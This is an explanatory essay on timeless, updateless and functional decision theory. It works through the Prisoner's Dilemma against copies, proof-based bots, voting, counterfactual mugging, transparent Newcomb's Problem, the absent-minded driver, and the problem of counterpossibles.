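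"Logical decision theory" is a later name for the whole family. Arbital classifies TDT as the member that uses ordinary interventions in a causal diagram where some nodes stand for logical facts. Nobody has a general method for drawing such diagrams, and Arbital expresses doubt that TDT can represent much beyond the same algorithm running in two places. Altair likewise says that no one has worked out how to tell when two processes perform the same or similar calculations, or what probabilities to attach to the arrows between them.

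*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges gaps of this kind but notes that philosophers usually state CDT with all its counterfactuals given. A philosopher's example supplies the diagram for either theory. But an agent who meets a real predictor has to judge whether his forecast depends on her reasoning or on something else about her, such as her genes, and TDT does not yet include a rule for this.

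## One answer for every copy of the reasoning

When a follower of TDT supposes that her computation gives some output, she supposes that it gives the same output everywhere it runs, including in any copy or simulation of her and in the mind of anyone who predicts her accurately.

Arbital compares this to imagining that 91 is prime. In fact 91 = 7 × 13, but someone who hasn't found the factors can sensibly ask what would follow if it were prime. She should then imagine it as prime every time, because she can see without knowing the factors that 91 can't be prime on some occasions and composite on others. In the same way, an agent who is still deciding can suppose that her reasoning leads to either choice, but not that it leads to one choice in her and another in her copy.

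Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say in *Functional Decision Theory* that the agent in Newcomb's Problem has a "twin" inside the Predictor's mind. Their theory, FDT, gives the same answers as TDT in all the cases below.

Yudkowsky lets one node in the diagram stand for two different computations, such as the agent's reasoning and a predictor's shortcut, if the agent is certain that they give the same answer. Any uncertainty she has about one answer then applies equally to the other.

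Copies can still act differently. Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that two copies may both decide to flip a coin and get different results. They may also see different things, and the computation can give a different output for each.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the original story they are arrested bank robbers, who cooperate by staying silent and defect by betraying each other. Arbital uses these payoffs in dollars, with the agent's first:

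| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two players play once, and each cares only about her own payoff. Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent. If their shared computation outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets $2. If it outputs "defect", both defect and she gets $1. A follower of TDT therefore cooperates out of self-interest. She ignores the $3 and $0 payoffs because she could get them only if the same computation gave two different answers.

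Flipping coins would not help the copies. If each cooperates with probability *p*, using her own coin, each expects

2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*

This is highest when *p* is 1, so they should always cooperate.

A causal reasoner uses the same credence *c* that the copy will cooperate for both of her options:

- Cooperating: 2*c*
- Defecting: 3*c* + 1(1 − *c*) = 1 + 2*c*

Defecting earns the agent $1 more than cooperating, whatever *c* is. The other player is in a separate room, and the agent can't affect what happens there.

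A causal theorist can accept that the other player is a copy and will make the same choice. If she expects to defect, she will expect the copy to defect too and set *c* at 0. Defecting then still pays $1, while cooperating pays nothing. After both have defected, each can blame her poor result on the other player's defection rather than on her own choice, since she would have got nothing by cooperating. A follower of TDT replies that if her reasoning had led her to cooperate, it would have led the copy to cooperate too.

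The two sides disagree in the same way about Newcomb's Problem. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing in 1979 that it has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version of the dilemma, the players each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Newcomb's Problem has the same four payoffs, with a full box in place of a copy who cooperates.

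A causal reasoner who rewrites her own algorithm will treat copies, like Predictors, differently depending on whether they came before or after the rewrite. Arbital notes that she will want to cooperate with a clone made after the rewrite but defect against one made before it, even if the earlier clone has rewritten itself in the same way.

### When the other player may not be a copy

Altair considers a player who might follow TDT or might choose in some other way. Let *r* be the probability that the other player runs the agent's own computation. Otherwise, the other player acts independently and cooperates with probability *c*. The expected payoffs are:

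- Cooperating: 2*r* + (1 − *r*) × 2*c*
- Defecting: 1*r* + (1 − *r*) × (1 + 2*c*) = 1 + (1 − *r*) × 2*c*

The difference is 2*r* − 1, so a follower of TDT cooperates when *r* is above 1/2, however likely an independent player is to cooperate. Cooperating gains her $1 against a copy and costs her $1 against an independent player, whatever that player does. Because the gain and the loss are equal, her choice depends only on which kind of player is more likely.

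The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, cooperating gains $999,000 against a copy and loses $1,000 against an independent player, so cooperating is better when *r* is above 0.001. At that threshold, if independent players choose by flipping a fair coin, the other player's move will match the agent's 50.05% of the time. An evidential reasoner is indifferent in Newcomb's Problem when the predictor has the same accuracy. In some versions of the dilemma, the cost of cooperating with an independent player depends on what that player does, so *c* also affects the answer.

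*r* is easy to confuse with how often the two players agree. With Arbital's payoffs, and players who flip coins when they choose independently, an *r* of 1/2 means that they agree 75% of the time. In Topper's dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. If the other player's choice matches the agent's 80% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 for cooperating and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 for defecting. At 70% these values are reversed, so the agent should defect. Cooperating can therefore be the worse choice even if the other player's choices match the agent's more often than chance.

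### Stones and programs

Knowing that the other player will cooperate is not enough to make a follower of TDT cooperate. Arbital gives the example of playing against a stone with the word "cooperate" written on it. If she cooperates, her move will certainly match the stone's, but the stone's move doesn't depend on her reasoning, so *r* is 0. She therefore defects and gets $3 instead of $2. If the stone has "defect" written on it, she also defects and gets $1 instead of nothing.

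She does cooperate with FairBot, a program that works out what the other player's program will do against it and makes the same move. FairBot is much simpler than she is, but its move depends on her decision, so cooperating gets her $2 and defecting gets her $1. A causal reasoner defects because its own act cannot change a move FairBot may already have made.

Two FairBots that simulate each other will never finish. A later version avoids this by searching for a proof that the other player will cooperate, and cooperating if it finds one. Two of these programs cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable, then the system can prove the statement. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The proof system can prove this, so by Löb's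 theorem it can also prove that both cooperate.

Altair notes that this works even when the two programs have different source code. But the program also cooperates with the stone, which loses it $1. Arbital describes another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with copies of itself and with the proof-searching FairBot but defects against the stone. PrudentBot never cooperates with a player who defects against it. When Altair wrote, it was an open question whether any program of this kind fully captured TDT.

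### Superrationality

Altair says that *superrationality*, an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, inspired TDT. In a game where everyone faces the same choice, superrational players assume that they will all reach the same answer by reasoning, so they compare only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, so superrational players cooperate.

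In the abstract of his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky says he will show that TDT formalizes superrationality, but the paper has no section on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Altair works through that case. The diagram shows why the players' answers match, and it lets the agent assign a probability to facing someone who reasons differently, a possibility that superrationality excludes by assumption. The method also works in Newcomb's Problem, where the Predictor doesn't face the agent's choice.

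### Voting with people who think alike

Arbital applies the idea to an election in which Kang gets 50,220 votes and Kodos gets 50,833. According to CDT, if one more Kang supporter had voted, Kang would have had 50,221 votes and still lost. Oddly, CDT also implies that if Kang wins by 8,001 votes to 8,000, each of his voters decided the election, since he would have lost if any one of them had switched sides. If he wins by 8,003 to 8,000, it implies that none of them made any difference.

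Now suppose that a Kang supporter who stayed home reasons about whether to vote in the same way as 900 other Kang supporters who stayed home. If that reasoning had led them all to vote, Kang would have gained 901 votes and won by 51,121 to 50,833. Nobody knows the margin in advance, but if a wide range of margins is about equally likely, 901 votes are about 901 times as likely as one vote to change the result, and the supporter still makes only one trip to the polls.

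If she is tempted to stay home and let the other 900 vote, and they reason as she does, they will be tempted too and will stay home if she does.

CDT can also recommend voting. A very small chance of deciding an election may be worth an hour to someone who cares about the millions of people the election affects. Under CDT, she also counts any votes she causes, for example by persuading a friend to go with her.

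It is hard to know which voters to include in the 901. Kodos's supporters may reason the same way about whether voting is worth the trouble. If 500 of the 901 prefer Kang and 401 prefer Kodos, their shared decision to vote gives Kang a net gain of only 99 votes, far fewer than the 614 he needed.

### How alike is alike enough?

Two people never have exactly the same beliefs and wants, but Yudkowsky thinks we can treat their reasoning as the same computation if they ask the same question and weigh the evidence in sufficiently similar ways. He imagines one person working out whether Mary should chew gum, given what is best for Mary, and another working out whether Norman should, given what is best for Norman. If each replaces the name with "I", they are asking the same question.

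How many people share a computation therefore depends on how much detail we leave out. Many people may ask themselves whether to cooperate with someone who thinks as they do, but if we include all their memories and habits of thought, no two people are asking quite the same question. Depending on the level of detail, *r* could be close to 1 or close to 0, which could change the agent's choice. TDT has no rule for choosing the right level, just as it has none for placing nodes in a diagram. Small differences can also matter a great deal, since two people who both find a decision difficult may choose differently for trivial reasons.

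Topper answers the objection that perfect copies are unrealistic by arguing that a computer program can have exact duplicates, and that if there is only one best way to decide, all ideal agents would use it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly imagine two species that independently discover the same theory of rational choice. These replies give an ordinary voter little reason to think her neighbors decide as she does, because most of them have never heard of TDT and may vote out of habit or duty. A defender can say that many of them ask themselves, "What if everyone like me stayed home?", which is an informal version of the same reasoning. But how many people decide this way is an empirical question, and Arbital's figure of 900 is only an illustration.

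One of Topper's examples suggests that people stop at different steps in the same line of reasoning. In a contest run by a Danish newspaper, 19,196 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to the guess closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone else chose at random, the average would be about 50, so the best guess would be 33.3. If everyone else realized this and chose 33.3, the best guess would be 22.2. Repeating the reasoning gives 14.8 and eventually 0. The winning guess was 21.6, so the average was about 32.4. Anyone who assumed that everybody would follow the reasoning to the end would have chosen 0 and lost.

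### A population of partial copies

Topper also simulated a population in which agents cannot always tell who reasons as they do. In each generation, 10,000 agents played his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times with randomly chosen partners. At the start, a third of them always defected, as causal reasoners would, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before each game, every agent received a signal of the other player's type, which was correct 90% of the time. After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed to a random type.

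If an FDT agent receives the signal "FDT", there is initially a 90% chance that the other player is also an FDT agent. If so, there is a 90% chance that the other player has received the same signal about her. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal make the same choice, so *r* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is above the threshold for his payoffs, which is again 1/2, so she cooperates. She defects when she receives either of the other signals. In the first generation, FDT agents had an average expected payoff of 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. Over 750 generations, FDT agents came to dominate the population.

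When the signal's accuracy was 60% or lower, FDT agents always defected and did no better than the defectors. At about 65%, they eventually took over. This is because cooperating is worthwhile for them only when *r* is above 1/2. With a 65% accurate signal, *r* starts at only 0.42, so FDT agents defect. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, *r* rises to 0.51, so they start cooperating. With a 60% accurate signal, *r* reaches only 0.45.

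FDT agents also took over when most of the population started as defectors, but only if some agents changed type at random. Topper reports that the FDT agents began cooperating with each other when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then they played exactly as the defectors did, so their numbers must have grown because of the random changes rather than better results.

Topper builds the similarity between FDT agents into the simulation, so it does not show that real people have partial copies. A causal theorist can also accept the result, since an agent's type causes the signal that other players receive, and can again say that a disposition may be profitable even if the act it produces is not rational. The simulation leaves out impostors, who look like FDT agents but always defect. With a 90% accurate signal, an impostor would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against FDT agents,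 who average only 6.7 against each other. A defender of FDT can reply that as impostors became more common, the signal would be weaker evidence of how the other player reasons, and FDT agents would stop cooperating once *r* fell below 1/2.

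## Choosing a whole policy before looking at the evidence

In most of the problems so far, the agent sees nothing important between hearing the rules and making her choice. If she does see something, a decision theory must include a rule for using it. The usual rule is to *update*. She gives zero probability to whatever the observation rules out, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and then compares her options.

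TDT, as Yudkowsky first stated it, returns a single output for the situation the agent now knows she is in. Its successors, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), have her choose a policy, which assigns an act to each thing she might observe. She chooses the policy using the probabilities she had before observing anything, then does what it assigns to what she observes.

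Writers often conflate two changes to how an agent compares her options. In TDT, she varies the output of her computation rather than her physical act. UDT and FDT keep this change and also have her compare options before, not after, she updates on the evidence.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* problem separates the two ideas. The Predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. He is honest, and she knows the rules. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the $100.

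Suppose he never makes a mistake. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, an agent who has updated on tails knows she will not get the $10,000. Paying now would only lose her $100, so she refuses.

The policy of paying is still better if the Predictor is much less accurate than this. If he is right with probability *p* both about agents who would pay and about agents who would refuse, the policy of paying beats the policy of refusing by 5,000(2*p* − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.505.

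TDT's diagram for this problem has an arrow from D, the output of the agent's computation, to the Predictor's forecast. But the forecast affects her winnings only if the coin lands heads, and after updating she gives heads a probability of zero. A TDT agent who updates on the coin therefore refuses to pay, as do causal and evidential reasoners. Yet before the toss she would have spent up to $4,950 to bind herself to pay, so she is dynamically inconsistent by Yudkowsky's own definition.

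Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that TDT did not solve this problem, which he described with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He thought paying was obviously the reflectively consistent answer, because an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. But he had no general theory that implied she should pay. It seemed to him that she should decide as if she did not know how the coin had landed, but he could not define this formally.

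His argument from rewriting is open to a reply. An agent who has just lost a toss can refuse to pay this time and rewrite herself to pay whenever she loses a later one, so that she keeps her $100 and still collects every future gain. A causal reasoner takes the same approach to a Predictor who examined her before she rewrote herself.

Yudkowsky did count Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves, even though a motorist who has reached town, like the agent who has seen the coin, has evidence that seems to remove any reason to pay. One reading of TDT's procedure explains both answers. The rescue is downstream of D, so when the motorist supposes that he refuses to pay, he must also suppose that the driver left him in the desert. The coin is not downstream of D, so it stays at tails whatever the agent supposes.

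### Dai's proposal

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a decision procedure with no separate updating step. He describes the agent as a program, S, that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. S also contains a program describing each possible world it cares about and a fixed probability for each world. For every output it could return, S works out how all these worlds would run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

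In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. (Dai makes heads the losing side, but swapping the labels doesn't change the result.) If S returns "pay" when its input is "tails", the agent ends up with nothing in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", the agent ends up with $100 in both. S therefore returns "pay" if the Predictor is accurate enough.

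An observation still matters to S because it is the input. S can also ignore many worlds without updating. If a world never runs S on the present input and does not otherwise depend on the result, it adds the same amount to the value of every output. In counterfactual mugging, S cannot ignore the heads world, because the Predictor's forecast there depends on what S returns for "tails".

Dai's second example shows that his procedure reproduces ordinary learning where learning is useful. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that appears. The rule with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball is drawn, for instance, the agent should say 4/9. A Bayesian who updated after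 each draw would give the same forecasts, but S finds them by choosing the rule that scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls could come out.

This first version of UDT chose an output only for the input the agent had received. That can fail when the best output for one input depends on the output for another. Suppose two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each pick A or B, and both win $10 if they pick differently. Copy 1 can't tell which letter is better without knowing what her algorithm returns for "2", and copy 2 has the same problem. In February 2010 Dai published a repair in which the agent chooses the best whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Such an agent can settle on "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", and both copies will find the same mapping if they break ties in the same way.

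### Policies without timeless reasoning

An agent can adopt either idea without the other. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein call them policy selection and logical counterfactuals, and credit UDT with combining the two.

| | Compares acts after updating | Compares policies before updating |
|---|---|---|
| Varies the physical act or policy | CDT | An updateless form of CDT |
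| Varies the output of the computation | TDT | UDT and FDT |

Their example concerns a program that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the program perfectly has written a virus that, once released, would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is sure that the program will pay. If the program follows CDT, it will pay once the virus is released, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

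An agent who follows an updateless form of CDT avoids the loss. Before anything has happened, the agent compares the policies "pay if the virus appears" and "refuse if the virus appears". The choice of policy will cause the researcher to act or hold back, so the agent chooses to refuse. A causal theorist can therefore accept policy selection without accepting any of Yudkowsky's claims about computations.

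But suppose the researcher bases his forecast on a copy of the program's original code, taken before the program could choose a policy. Nothing the program does now can causally affect the copy's behavior, so a program that follows even the updateless form of CDT pays. A program that follows UDT refuses, because UDT treats the program and the copy as running the same computation, with the same output.

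Policy selection is older than UDT. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among overall policies, and to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a decision procedure similar to Dai's.

### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT as an instruction for picking an act. If Dₓ stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure when its input is *x*, the formula is:

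FDT(P, G, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Dₓ = *a*))

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is everything the agent has observed.
- P is the agent's probability distribution, which she has not updated on *x*.
- G is a graph of what depends on what. It includes dependence on the results of computations as well as on physical causes.
- *a* is one of the acts available to her.
- do(Dₓ = *a*) is Pearl's intervention, applied to the node Dₓ.
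- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value after the intervention.
- argmaxₐ picks the act *a* that makes this expected value largest.

The corresponding formula for CDT is:

CDT(P, G, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

In CDT's formula, the intervention is on ACT, the physical act. The formula also conditions on OBS = *x*, so the agent discards every possibility in which she would have observed something else. FDT's formula has no such condition, and the observation appears only in the label of the node. If an FDT agent sees *y* instead of *x*, she keeps the same probabilities and intervenes on a different node.

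This formula, like Dai's first proposal, still selects one act for one observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a policy, π, and then looks up the act that π assigns to *x*:

π\* = argmax over π of E(V | do(D = π)), and the agent does π\*(*x*)

Here D is the complete mapping that her procedure outputs. Their paper uses the simpler formula because, as far as they can tell, the two versions differ only in some problems with more than one agent.

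### The transparent Newcomb's Problem

If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see whether the Predictor has put the million in the large box before she decides whether to take the thousand as well. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the Predictor is right 99% of the time, and he fills the large box if and only if he predicts that she will leave the thousand behind when she sees that box full.

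An agent who sees a full box and updates on it is certain that it contains $1,000,000. She gets $1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes only that one. EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does, because her choice can no longer give her evidence about what the box contains.

Gibbard and Harper discussed a similar case in 1978, in which people look into the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand. They judged that anyone who finds a million and leaves the thousand acts irrationally under both EDT and CDT. Almost everyone who got rich in such an experiment would therefore be irrational by both theories. So a defender of EDT who asks causal theorists why they aren't rich has to answer the same question here.

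*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that an agent who can see the boxes has four policies to choose from instead of two. The first column of payoffs below uses Yudkowsky and Soares's rule. The second uses a stricter rule from Gary Drescher's book, under which the Predictor fills the box only if he expects the agent to leave the thousand whether she sees the box full or empty.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average, Yudkowsky and Soares's rule | Average, Drescher's rule |
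|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

FDT recommends the policy that is best by Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, which is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. If an agent who sees a full box sets D_full to "take both", the graph implies that the Predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. She would then be looking at an empty box, and a different node would control what she does. She expects about $990,000 from taking one box and about $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one.

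Under Drescher's rule, the best policy is stranger, because the agent must take only the large box even if she can see that it is empty. The Predictor is wrong about such an agent one time in a hundred, and she then gets nothing.

The stricter rule also shows why it can matter whether the agent chooses an act or a policy. Suppose she expects to take both boxes if the large one is empty. The single-act formula then gives $10,990 for taking only the large box when it is full and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes both. If she expects to take both when the large box is full, she also does better to take both when it is empty. Each half of the policy "always take both" therefore makes the other half the better choice, and an agent who revises one act at a time may never abandon it. Comparing all four policies would lead her to the one worth $990,000.

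Yudkowsky and Soares admit that leaving a visible thousand dollars looks odd, but they distrust that intuition. The transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, yet some philosophers would take both boxes in the first and pay the driver in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that we picture the money in the first problem and the dying motorist in the second, or that refusing to pay the driver feels like a betrayal.

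They also argue from the value of information. Economists generally hold that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, but an evidential reasoner facing transparent boxes does expect this. If she could blindfold herself, she would face the ordinary problem again, take one box and expect $990,000. Without the blindfold she expects $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. An FDT agent would pay nothing, because seeing the full box does not change her choice. A causal reasoner would not want the blindfold either, since she takes both boxes with or without it.

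### The absent-minded driver

An agent who updates on the evidence departs from the best policy in counterfactual mugging and the transparent problem. A problem from game theory shows that updating does not always have this result, and that adopting only one of the two ideas behind UDT can do harm.

A driver is on his way home at night. He wants to leave the highway at the second of two intersections, but they look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Since he cannot tell the intersections apart, all he can plan is to continue with some probability *p* whenever he reaches one. The plan's value is:

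4*p*(1 − *p*) + 1*p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always leaving is worth 0.

Now suppose that he has made this plan and reaches an intersection. He comes to the first on every trip and to the second on two trips out of three, so three of every five intersections he reaches are first ones. He updates, and gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. He also reasons that he will make the same decision at both, because nothing distinguishes them. If he continues with probability *p* at both, he expects 4*p* − 3*p*² from the first intersection and 4 − 3*p* from the second, so his expected payoff is:

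3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 1/3, so he abandons his plan. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 averages only 1 per trip. He might notice that the figure of 3/5 came from the old plan and work it out again. If he repeats this until his probabilities match his behavior, he settles on *p* = 4/9, which averages about 1.19, still less than his original plan.

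His mistake is to count some effects twice. When he imagines being at the first intersection, he includes the effect his decision will have at the second, and he includes that effect again when he imagines being at the second.

In a 1997 paper, the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry have the driver update on his location but treat what he does at the other intersection as fixed. Suppose he expects to continue there with probability 2/3. If he is at the first intersection, leaving is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he is at the second, leaving is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1. He therefore compares:

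- Continuing: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6
- Leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to change his plan. No other plan is stable. If he expected to continue less than two-thirds of the time, he would want to continue now, and if he expected to continue more often than that, he would want to leave.

The driver can thus reach 2/3 in two ways. He can update on where he is and vary only his present act, as a causal reasoner would, or he can leave out that update and vary his acts at both intersections together, as UDT recommends. He gets the wrong answer if he updates on where he is and also varies both acts together, as he would if he added ordinary updating to TDT's rule that one computation has one output.

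Holding the other intersection fixed can lead to a bad plan. Suppose leaving at the first intersection is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The best plan is to continue at both intersections. But a driver who expects to leave at every intersection knows that he is at the first. If he continued, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. The best plan is always consistent with this kind of on-the-spot reasoning, but here a bad plan is too. The driver is like a causal reasoner who defects against her copy because she expects the copy to defect.

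### When updating is the best policy

In ordinary life, an agent who updates and then picks the best act will usually be following the best policy. Suppose that the probability of each observation *x* does not depend on her policy, that she makes only one observation, and that her payoff after observing *x* depends only on the act π(*x*) that her policy assigns to it. The value of the policy is then:

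EU(π) = Σ P(*x*) × EU(π(*x*) | *x*)

Each observation has its own term in the sum, and she can maximize each term without affecting the others. Multiplying by P(*x*) does not change which act is best for *x*. She will therefore do equally well if she waits to see *x* and then maximizes only its term. This is why Dai's program makes the same forecasts about the urn as someone who updates.

Each of the three problems breaks one of these assumptions. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after heads depends on what the policy assigns to tails. In the transparent Newcomb's Problem, the probability of seeing a full box depends on what the agent would do on seeing it. In the driver's case, the driver can make the same observation twice in a single trip.

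Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy does better than updating if the two methods disagree, because an agent who chooses policies can always adopt the policy of doing whatever an updating agent would do, while an updating agent cannot always do what the best policy requires. Like the proof that nobody outperforms Gloria, their argument is short because they measure success by a policy's average payoff, calculated in advance. Someone who thinks an agent should be judged by what she can expect given everything she knows will reject that measure.

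### The objection that this ignores evidence

Critics can say that an agent who pays the Predictor after seeing tails is ignoring something she knows. By the usual standard of rational belief, we should use all our evidence. She knows for certain that no $10,000 is coming, yet she pays $100 as though it might. An agent who leaves the thousand when she can see that both boxes are full seems to make the same mistake more obviously, since she treats the contents of a box as unknown while looking at the money.

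Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an FDT agent ignores her observations, since her observations determine which node she intervenes on. She also does not need to have any false beliefs. Suppose that, after the coin has landed tails, a bystander offers her an even bet on how it landed. The policy of betting on tails after seeing tails always wins, so she bets on tails. She is as willing to bet as anyone else, and differs only in counting her payoff in the heads world when she decides what to do in the tails world.

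This answers the objection that she reasons badly about the coin, but it does not explain why she should care about a payoff in a world she knows is not real. A critic can accept that her beliefs are correct and still say that she wasted $100.

Soares and Fallenstein suggest that such an agent acts, in a sense, as though she cannot tell whether she is really making the observation or is part of someone's prediction of her. In counterfactual mugging, a Predictor who gets heads has to work out how she would respond to tails. If he does this by running a detailed simulation of her, the simulated agent also sees tails, so an agent who sees tails can't rule out that the coin landed heads and she is the simulation. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the real agent's money, the expected value of paying is ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, even after she has used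 all her evidence.

On this account, the agent can update on the evidence and still have reason to pay. But this works only if the simulation is detailed enough for her to wonder whether she is in it. A Predictor who takes a shortcut may forecast her choice without creating anyone who seems to see a coin. UDT tells her to pay in that case too, but the simulation reply gives her no reason to.

On the transparent boxes problem, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an FDT agent who imagines seeing something other than what she sees is no more deluded than a causal reasoner, who imagines an unerring Predictor making a mistake. Neither imagined case will ever happen, and they think we should prefer the way of imagining that makes agents richer.

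That answer does not carry over easily to counterfactual mugging. An agent who would take both boxes if she saw that both were full usually finds one empty, so her way of choosing affects what she sees, but it cannot affect how a fair coin lands. Someone could therefore leave the thousand when she sees two full boxes, because she probably would not be seeing them if she were disposed to take both, and still refuse to pay after tails.

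An updateless agent also needs to know whose standpoint to judge a policy from. In the discussion below Dai's proposal, one participant suggests that a program should return whatever its creator would have entered in a table of ideal outputs for the input it receives. Such a program pays in counterfactual mugging, since its creator would have wanted the $4,950. The participant also imagines two people who each design a program to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against the other's, with the code of both programs hidden. If these two people would defect against each other, each should design a program that defects, even if the programs would have cooperated if left to reason for themselves.

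The choice of probabilities raises a similar difficulty. Suppose that, before meeting anyone, the agent thought she was equally likely to meet the usual Predictor or a hostile being. The hostile being also tosses a coin, and on heads he takes $10,000 from anyone who would pay the usual Predictor after tails. The policy of paying is then worth ½ × 4,950 − ½ × 5,000 = −$25, so she should refuse. She should still refuse after she has met the usual Predictor and knows that the hostile being does not exist, because an updateless agent still counts possibilities that her evidence has ruled out. A defender can reply that no sensible agent would have thought the hostile being so likely. But UDT takes the agent's starting probabilities as given, and whether she should pay depends on them.

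## What would follow if the computation gave another answer

In TDT, UDT and FDT, the agent supposes that her computation returns one output, then another, and asks what else would be true in each case. But a computation with a given input has only one output, so she has to ask what would follow from outputs that are logically impossible.

A *counterpossible* is a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible. CDT doesn't need counterpossibles, because an agent could have moved her hand differently without breaking any law of logic. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* also treats this lack as one of FDT's main challenges.

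The missing part of FDT's formula is the graph G, which lists what depends on what. Given G, the agent can work out the rest by Pearl's method. Ideally, she would have an operation that takes any logical statement and returns the probabilities she should use if she supposes it is true, but nobody has defined one. Nobody has explained how to work out G from observation either, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

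They consider whether the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if she decided by some *other* function, one that does return "take both boxes". Running such a function is possible, but the Predictor modelled the function she actually runs. To keep his forecast in line with her choice, she would have to suppose that everyone who models her actual function gets the other function's answer, which is the same impossible supposition.

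Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why an agent shouldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes here". Such agents are possible, so the supposition is logically consistent. It seems to be enough for Newcomb's Problem, where the agent's character is an ordinary physical cause of the forecast. It is less useful to someone who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, because her character doesn't cause the copy's.

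### Why ordinary logic does not supply the rule

In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so every conditional with a false first half is true. Logicians also accept the *principle of explosion*, that anything follows from a contradiction. So if an agent in fact takes one box, logic supports "if my computation returned 'take both boxes', the opaque box would be empty". It equally supports the conclusion that the box would be full or, as Schwarz adds, that it would contain a round square.

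The way mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions is no use here. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. None of these primes divides the result, so there must be another prime. This contradicts the supposition, so they reject it. An agent who reasoned this way about her own outputs would find that every output she doesn't return leads to every outcome, because anything follows from a contradiction.

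Probability theory doesn't fill the gap either. The probability that the box is full given that she takes both boxes is the probability that it is full and she takes both, divided by the probability that she takes both. If she is certain that she won't take both, this means dividing zero by zero, which is undefined.

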